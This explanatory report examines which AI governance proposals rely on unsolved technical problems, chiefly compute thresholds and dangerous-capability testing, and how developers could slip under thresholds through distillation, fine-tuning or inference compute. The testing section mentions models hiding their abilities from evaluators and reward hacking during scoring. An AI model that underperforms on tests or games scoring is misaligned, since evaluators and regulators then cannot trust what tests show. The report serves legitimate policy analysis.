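# Which AI governance proposals depend on unsolved technical problems

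## What does it mean for an AI policy to depend on an unsolved technical problem?

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and company commitments meant to steer the development and use of AI systems. Much of it is ordinary administration, in which companies file reports, officials read them and courts settle disputes. But many of the best-known proposals also assume that someone can perform a technical task, such as recognising a dangerous model before its release, marking an AI-generated image so that the mark survives editing, or finding out what a rival country's data centre is computing. Good methods exist for some of these tasks, but others have no known method, or only one that fails when someone tries to defeat it.

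In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities advance. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each company needs a way to check that the others have slowed too. By early September, a group of US state legislators was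 calling on the companies, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), to set up a pacing framework "immediately" and to make it "independently verifiable by third parties". That request depends on some of the tools that the employees had described as missing.

The ability to check is a *technical dependency*, meaning something that must be technically possible for a policy to work as written. One way to find a policy's dependencies is to imagine that the law has passed, the agency has its budget and staff, and no court or foreign government objects. Any step the agency still could not carry out is a technical dependency. A lack of money or political will can also make a policy fail, but computer science research cannot fix either problem.

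### Training, weights, inference and chips

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called *weights*, often hundreds of billions of them. *Training* sets the weights. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text or other data, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or change it with a little more training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called *open-weight*, and anyone can download it. The developer cannot recall the copies.

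Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For the common kind of language model, engineers estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because each weight is used in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program calculates the correction. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

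*AI chips* are processors that perform many such operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a widely used model from 2022, can perform about 10^15 per second at the numerical precision common in training, and a real training run might get 40% of that. At this rate, the example above would occupy 10,000 chips for about 18 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why regulators like this part of the process: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect; governments can restrict who buys the chips; and FLOP can be counted. Weights have none of these advantages, because they are a file that fits on a few hard drives. However, the same chips can be used for training, inference or a climate simulation, so an inspector who has counted them does not yet know what they are doing.

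### Which policies need a new technique

Some policies need only administrative capacity. A register of large models, a duty to report serious incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers require a statute, an office and competent staff. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that lawmakers have spent most of their effort on what the rules should be and too little on this kind of administrative machinery, and offers registration of frontier models as an example. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends incident reporting, together with third-party audits under government oversight, as a way for officials to learn about risks without drastically increasing their own capacity.

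Policies that need only administrative work can still be hard to carry out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify that US agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Registration can also come to depend on technical capabilities when the thing being registered changes. Hadfield also proposes registers for autonomous AI agents, which require someone to be able to tell which registered agent is behind a given action.

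Other policies work today and would work better with a new technique. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips with licences, customs data and blacklists. A chip that could prove its own location would help to catch diversion that the paperwork misses, but the controls already operate without it. Cloud companies can also check their own customers' identities now, but Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one company can still spread the work over several others.

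Other policies fail without the technique. An order to remove knowledge of pathogens from a model achieves little if a user can restore that knowledge with brief further training. A government that distrusts the other parties to a treaty capping training runs has no reason to comply with it unless it can detect their breaches. For such policies, a technique that only partly works can do harm, because people may think they are protected and don't need to look for something better.

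It can be hard to tell from poor results whether a policy depends on an unsolved technical problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of what AI developers disclose, gave them an average of 89% for reporting their models' capabilities and 15% for reporting their effects on the world. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) suggests that the low score may partly reflect developers having little to report, because they have no good way to measure those effects. A stricter disclosure law would help if companies are withholding the information, but it would only create paperwork if nobody knows how to collect it.

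*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. The text from the Council of the EU lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the grounds for the delay. These standards offer companies technical solutions for meeting their legal duties. Not all of the delay is evidence of unsolved science, since standards committees work by consensus and can be slow with settled technology too. But a committee cannot write down a test for robustness or accuracy that nobody has devised, and until it publishes a standard, companies have only the statute's general wording to work from.

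### The 2024 comparison of policy texts with the state of the art

The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and Undheim, 2024) described significant gaps between what governments want from AI regulation and the technical means of achieving it. To identify what engineers would have to supply, it compared what policy documents from public bodies in the EU, the United States and China called for with what existing techniques could deliver in four areas: data, compute, models and outputs. The Stanford brief and the law review article behind it, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), had covered similar ground earlier. But the article examined four regulatory designs (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and weighed institutional obstacles as well as technical ones.

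Some laws set requirements for training data that are hard to check. The AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to use lawfully sourced data and to improve its accuracy and diversity. But a large language model learns from trillions of words, too many for any staff to read, and automatic filters miss some bad data and remove some good data. An outside inspector would also need to verify that the model was trained on a given data set, which Bucknall lists among the field's open problems.

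President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough internal networking. Companies could comply because they know what they run and what they pay for, but Reuel and colleagues noted that the government had no technical means of verifying the reports. The problem remained after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures from the developers, and that none set up an independent technical check. A reporting rule like this therefore depends on an unsolved technical problem only if the regulator does not trust the companies' reports.

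The difficulty with models is testing them. The same US order relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Testers can report the problems they find, but they have a much weaker basis for saying that there are no others. Two years after the comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed gaps in scientific understanding as a limit on reliable evaluation of general-purpose AI. Defining what to test for is also difficult. According to the 2023 Stanford brief, turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into something measurable involves value judgements and in some cases may not be technically feasible.

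All three governments turned to labels or hidden marks for AI-generated content, and the EU made marking a legal duty. Bucknall recalls that watermarking was a "massive thing in policymaking circles" when nobody knew whether a watermark could resist a determined attempt to remove it. He also complains that policymakers often had not decided what the mark was for. Researchers can't build to a specification that doesn't exist, so closing these gaps is partly the job of the people who write the rules.

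Reuel and Bucknall later led a group of more than 30 experts who mapped the open questions in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024, revised 2025). The think tank interface, in its summary of the paper, describes a shortage of information about where intervention is needed and how well it would work, and a shortage of tools for carrying it out. The paper arranges the questions in a grid. One axis lists the targets a policy can act on, which are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. The other lists six capacities a policymaker might want, which are assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation (turning an aim into a technical specification) and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem. Red-teaming, for example, falls under assessment of models, and proving what a model was trained on falls under verification of data. Researchers have since applied the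 six capacities to particular fields, as *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) does for diplomacy and statecraft.

### Maturity levels, and against whom

A grid of open problems shows where techniques are missing but not how near they are. For that, Ansari adapts the technology readiness levels that engineers use, a nine-step scale which NASA developed and which runs from a basic principle (1) to a system proven in operation (9). Ansari applies a condensed version with four *maturity levels* to 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI:

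- *Deployable* (levels 7 to 9): a working prototype or a production system exists.
- *Near-term* (levels 4 to 6): engineers have work to do, but no fundamental research stands in the way.
- *Needs research* (levels 2 and 3): the idea is technically plausible and nobody has a working prototype.
- *Speculative* (level 1): there is a concept and no clear path to building it.

The ratings are Ansari's judgements from reading published literature, not the results of laboratory tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari devised the scale for hardware, but its definitions are not specific to chips and apply about as well to watermarks or safety tests.

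A technique's level is hard to interpret without knowing the *adversary*, the party the technique must hold against. For example, some software uses a data centre's power use, network traffic and processor activity to infer whether the machines are training an AI model. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model architectures under cooperative conditions, where nobody was disguising the work. No one has systematically tested such a classifier against an operator who makes a training run resemble something else, and accuracy also drops when the operator splits the run among several cloud providers. Ansari therefore rates the technique as deployable in cooperative settings and near-term where it must withstand evasion.

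Most AI policies have to account for cooperative companies, companies or users that cheat, and states. When a company cooperates, a technique only has to withstand error and carelessness. A company or user that cheats will look for the easiest way around it, such as altering firmware, disguising a workload, or paraphrasing a text to remove its watermark. A state with specialised laboratories can open a chip and rewire its circuits, although Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The greater worry is that a state could plant a weakness during design or manufacture, so that every chip in a production run carries it. Ansari also describes an intermediate group of well-funded organisations outside government, which could use commercially available equipment to extract a chip's secret keys from fluctuations in its power use.

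What counts as solving the problem also depends on the adversary. Perfect resistance to tampering is probably out of reach against a state that has the chips in its own buildings, and Ansari argues that governance does not need it. Against companies and private groups, it is enough if cheating costs more than complying. Against a state, tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses seals, accounts and visits to detect the diversion of nuclear material. This is a lower standard than "tamper-proof", the word many proposals use, and some techniques that are not tamper-proof may meet it.

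The main proposals for governing AI each raise a question of this kind:

| Proposal | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds: legal duties above a set amount of training compute | Does training compute show which models are dangerous? |
| Capability evaluations: required tests for dangerous abilities | Can a test establish what a model is able to do? |
| Licensing: no release without a regulator's approval | Can a regulator know that a model is safe enough? |
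| Human oversight: a person who supervises the system | Can people follow what an AI system is doing, and stop it in time? |
| Removal of knowledge: models without hazardous or unlawful content | Does the knowledge stay out once someone tries to restore it? |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Does the mark last when people edit, copy or attack the content? |
| Chip tracking: export controls that follow the chip after its sale | Can a chip prove where it is? |
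| On-chip controls: hardware that meters or blocks certain uses | Can a chip report or limit what it computes, even in its owner's hands? |
| Pacing agreements and treaties that limit AI development | Can outsiders verify that everyone is keeping to the limits? |

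## Does training compute show which models are dangerous?

Lawmakers who want strict rules for only the most dangerous models need a way to identify those models, preferably before release. A *compute threshold* identifies them by how much compute was used to train them. A developer that uses more than a set amount takes on legal duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. This works if someone can measure the compute, if models trained with more compute are more dangerous, and if a regulator can tell when a company underreports its compute.

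### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lowest compute threshold now in force. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The rule has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a law under which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies have the power to verify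 their claims. New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (October 2026).

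| Law or proposal | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Not law |

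### Counting the operations

A developer can easily estimate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas it can test the model's abilities only once the model exists. By the 6 × N × D estimate, the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights (N) and 15 trillion training tokens (D) takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the EU's line. The same model would cross the line with about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, roughly matches this example, and the 405-billion-weight model that followed it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

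The estimate is less straightforward for newer designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, and N counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model rivalled the leading American models of its time on many tests. The formula also leaves out abandoned runs, reinforcement learning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. A law has to specify which of these count, or two honest companies will report different totals for the same work.

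An outsider without access to N and D would have to estimate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved. That fraction is hard for an outsider to determine. For 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days, the total is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% of peak speed and 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%, so the run could fall on either side of the EU threshold.

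### What happens to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better training data, model designs and training methods. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that the compute required falls by two-thirds each year. It would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A new model with this ability could stay under California's threshold almost immediately and under the EU's in a little over two years.

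Between early 2023 and late 2024, the compute needed to reach a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 7.5, or about threefold a year. That figure covers only improvements that spread across the industry. Differences between individual developers are much larger. Among smaller models, the least efficient developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as the most efficient. Models trained with the same amount of compute in the same year can therefore have very different capabilities.

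More recent evidence comes from *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026, and two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed them with a colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The figures covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The researchers plotted loss against release date and fitted a line with one bend, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,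 roughly seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and 17% a year after it.

This is surprising because, under the standard scaling laws, each further drop in loss of a given size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily. The bend could have two causes, which have opposite implications for thresholds and which a plot of loss against date can't distinguish. If better algorithms caused it, 10^26 FLOP now produces a much stronger model than it did a year ago, and a threshold meant to track a given ability would have to fall much faster than threefold a year. If OpenAI instead started much bigger training runs, its models crossed the threshold, which worked as intended.

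A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* for a mixture of explanations, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, but thinks one unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says that two broader indices of model capability show no matching bend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long output. One company's loss curve is weak evidence for choosing a new legal threshold, but it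 is a reason not to assume that the old rate of threefold a year still holds.

Some of the most capable models in the world appear to fall below the 10^26 FLOP line that California and New York chose to identify such models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his statement and his view that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had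 left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

### Getting the ability without the compute

Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold even when nobody is trying to avoid it. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold can also fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on inference. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified these four options, which Ansari (2026) summarises in a second paper, *Beyond Training*, on the governance of inference.

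*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model a little more, usually on a narrow subject. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model above on a billion tokens of specialist text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of the compute used in the original run. If the same company did both, the law adds the two amounts together, and the total barely changes. If a different company downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them, someone has to decide which company's total includes the fine-tuning compute. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the second company as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than about a third of the original compute, a level that dangerous fine-tuning would almost never reach.

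*Model expansion* enlarges a trained model, for instance by adding layers, so that the larger model doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. A developer that reports only the compute from the last stage of training will understate the total. This is mainly a flaw in how reporting rules are drafted, and a rule that counts all the compute used to produce the weights fixes it, provided that the developer knows how the original model was trained.

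*Distillation* is harder to deal with. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's compute count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor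 among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

Distillation matters for a compute threshold on either account, because a company can combine it with its own good engineering. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. But to apply such a clause to an uncooperative company, a regulator would have to prove which model's outputs were used to train the distilled model.

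Extra *inference* compute, unlike the other methods, requires no more training. The simplest form is to run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer, which works when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes experiments that ran models up to thousands of times on programming and mathematics problems. The returns were roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of attempts.

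Repeated sampling on a single problem takes relatively little compute. Inference takes about 2N operations per token, so a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each with the 70-billion-weight model need about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a system that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the trade-off between training and inference compute surely varies from task to task. Ansari also finds that the EU and US thresholds and the UK's voluntary arrangements all ignore inference. Customers often add the inference compute themselves, and a duty on the developer doesn't cover them.

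Reinforcement learning counts as training, at least in California and the EU, but for years it made models much more capable while adding few FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives this as the reason GPT-5 could become the best model available in August 2025 with less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning and similar methods had used a small part of the training compute, and expanding them produced large gains. Epoch AI expected later models to return to larger training runs. In a separate analysis, it found that capabilities began to rise faster at about the time companies expanded both inference compute and reinforcement learning. One of its four measures, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such change. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting.

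Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Almost all of the progress between them must therefore have come from later stages and from the shift to reasoning models.

### Raise the line or lower it?

The compute needed for a given ability is falling while companies' budgets grow. According to Ansari's hardware study, compute for frontier training doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss some models with the ability that worried lawmakers, while covering more and more ordinary models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

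People who agree that the compute thresholds are out of date disagree about which way to move them. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold and relieve their own companies. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The statutes are vague about what the thresholds are for. Raising them makes sense if the law is meant to cover the few most advanced models of the day, and lowering them makes sense if it is meant to catch a particular ability.

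David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he puts at around 10^27, and that compliance costs would favour rich companies over small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Sacks's figure and McCandlish's can both be right if the biggest models use 10^27 and some other frontier models use less than a tenth of that, but then no single number separates the frontier from the rest. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100 chips at 40% of their peak takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Few independent developers spend that much on one model today. A well-funded start-up might, and the price will keep falling, so the objection about cost gets stronger each year the threshold stays the same.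 A revenue floor like California's would answer most of this objection.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejects using training compute to identify dangerous models. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, with more compute not always meaning more risk, and that the approach ignores what people do with a model after training. Evidence from 2026 strongly supports her first point, since 61-fold differences in efficiency and frontier models below 10^26 are hard to reconcile with a stable relationship.

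Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. They argued against using compute alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. A filter can make mistakes as long as a better test follows. A major advantage of this one is that it is easy to apply, because most models are far below any of the thresholds and their developers can confirm this with one multiplication. Erben and colleagues worked out in detail how the EU could define, measure and update its threshold, and recommended raising it to 10^26 with regular reviews. They limited their scheme to training and left inference as an open problem.

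This defence holds for models that a filter wrongly includes, since closer examination can clear them. It is much weaker for models below the threshold, because they are never examined closely. A regulator that uses compute as a filter should therefore set the threshold low and offer a quick way to exempt models that were wrongly included. The experts Bertuzzi mentions, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported letting companies rebut the presumption of risk and revising the threshold.

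### Other triggers

Some of the proposed replacements avoid the technical problem. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that duties should apply to companies, such as those that spend more than a set sum on AI research and development, instead of to individual models. An accountant can check that figure. A company-level trigger covers every model a large laboratory makes, however efficient, including models it uses only internally. It leaves out a small company with a distilled or fine-tuned model, so it is better suited to laws about how the leading developers behave than to laws about who may have a dangerous model. California's November 2026 review goes further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced its recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap the use of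 AI to design its own successors.

A *capability trigger* imposes duties based on what a model can do. The EU already has one in Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A capability trigger is probably the best available way to cover dangerous models below the threshold, but it works only if someone tests those models and the tests are good enough to justify the decision.

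Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, since developers can measure it exactly and it reflects improvements in algorithms. Pachocki (2026) proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the source of the figures METR analysed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own curve and a list of drawbacks, the main one being that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on how a developer splits text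 into tokens and which data it chooses, so comparisons between companies' figures mean little.

The most modest proposal is to keep using a compute threshold but revise it regularly. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a legal definition that changes with the technology. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason, but it sets no formula or timetable. As of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. A good revision would need data on recent models' training compute, which most companies keep secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure had a competitive downside. Lawmakers could require companies to give these figures to the regulator in confidence, which would need no new technique.

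### How ready each part is

Counting training compute is ready to use if the company cooperates. It still needs an agreed rule on what to include, which a standards body could write in months.

A regulator's ability to detect a false report of training compute depends on where the company trains. If the company rents all its chips from one cloud provider, the provider's billing records already show the chip-hours, and Ansari's hardware study rates this check as deployable. If it splits the work among several providers, they would have to coordinate their identity checks, which Ansari rates as near-term. If it trains in its own data centre or a state's, the regulator can check electricity use instead, but no published study gives the false alarm rate for this method. Counters built into the chips would measure compute directly, but they still need research.

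Training compute can already serve as a first filter for large general-purpose models from cooperative companies. Using it to measure how dangerous even those models are requires more research, because nobody has a reliable way to convert FLOP into ability that accounts for new algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference. The filter fails today against a company that wants to stay below the compute threshold, and methods that use as little compute as fine-tuning are enough to defeat it. Counting compute more accurately would not fix this, because finding a dangerous model below the threshold requires examining the model itself.

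## Can tests establish what a model is able to do?

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model is able to do. Regulators care most about tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Such a test can identify a dangerous model that falls below a compute threshold.

### Policies that depend on tests

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. To meet these requirements, companies that sign the July 2025 code of practice should try to bring out everything a model can do, guard against the model hiding its abilities, and in most cases use outside evaluators. The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold also depends on such tests.

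Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties safeguards to measured abilities. When a model reaches a stated level in biology or hacking, for instance, the company adds protection for the model's weights or blocks certain requests. Proposals for mandatory outside testing would have much the same tests run by someone with less reason to be lenient.

Ruling out an ability with a test is much harder than detecting one. Detection is enough for a rule that adds safeguards when a model passes, but a rule that lets a company do without safeguards when the model fails needs the test to rule the ability out.

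### Why failure proves little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time rather than a lack of ability. To conclude that the ability is absent, testers have to argue that their *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the model's best performance, was good enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling, on capabilities".

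Chance alone makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds at a task 39% of the time will still fail six independent attempts in a row about once in 20 tests, so six failures do not rule out a fairly high success rate. To rule out rates above 1% with the same confidence, testers need about 300 failures in a row. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. This calculation also assumes that the attacker's prompts and tools are no better than the testers'.

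Showing that a model has an ability takes much less evidence than showing that it lacks one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. It built working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. The working exploits show that the model has this ability, whether or not the testers used the best prompts.

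### Building, running and scoring a test

METR has documented its methods in unusual detail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to about 30 hours. Each task has instructions, sometimes starting files, and a way to score the result automatically. To find out how hard the tasks were, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

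To take the test, a model needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and feeds the results back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set. Next they check for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

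METR turns the results into a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon for 50%, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a 10-hour horizon would then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks. If the curve held that far down, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

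A test for a dangerous ability follows the same steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 14 hours. The model gets a starting point, hacking tools and a token limit, and its score is the number of steps it completes. In March 2026 AISI published results for seven models released over 18 months. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22. A pass-or-fail test would have given all seven models zero, hiding the trend. However, no defenders were watching the simulated network, so the scores don't show how the models would do against a well-guarded company.

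### Weak elicitation

AISI also found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved the results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money to do this, but no technical skill. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the models, and even the results at 100 million don't show how the models would perform with a billion.

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and tests score a refusal as a failure, even when the model could have done the task. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds available. If the company plans to release the weights, the framework also calls for fine-tuning the model during testing, because users could do the same after release.

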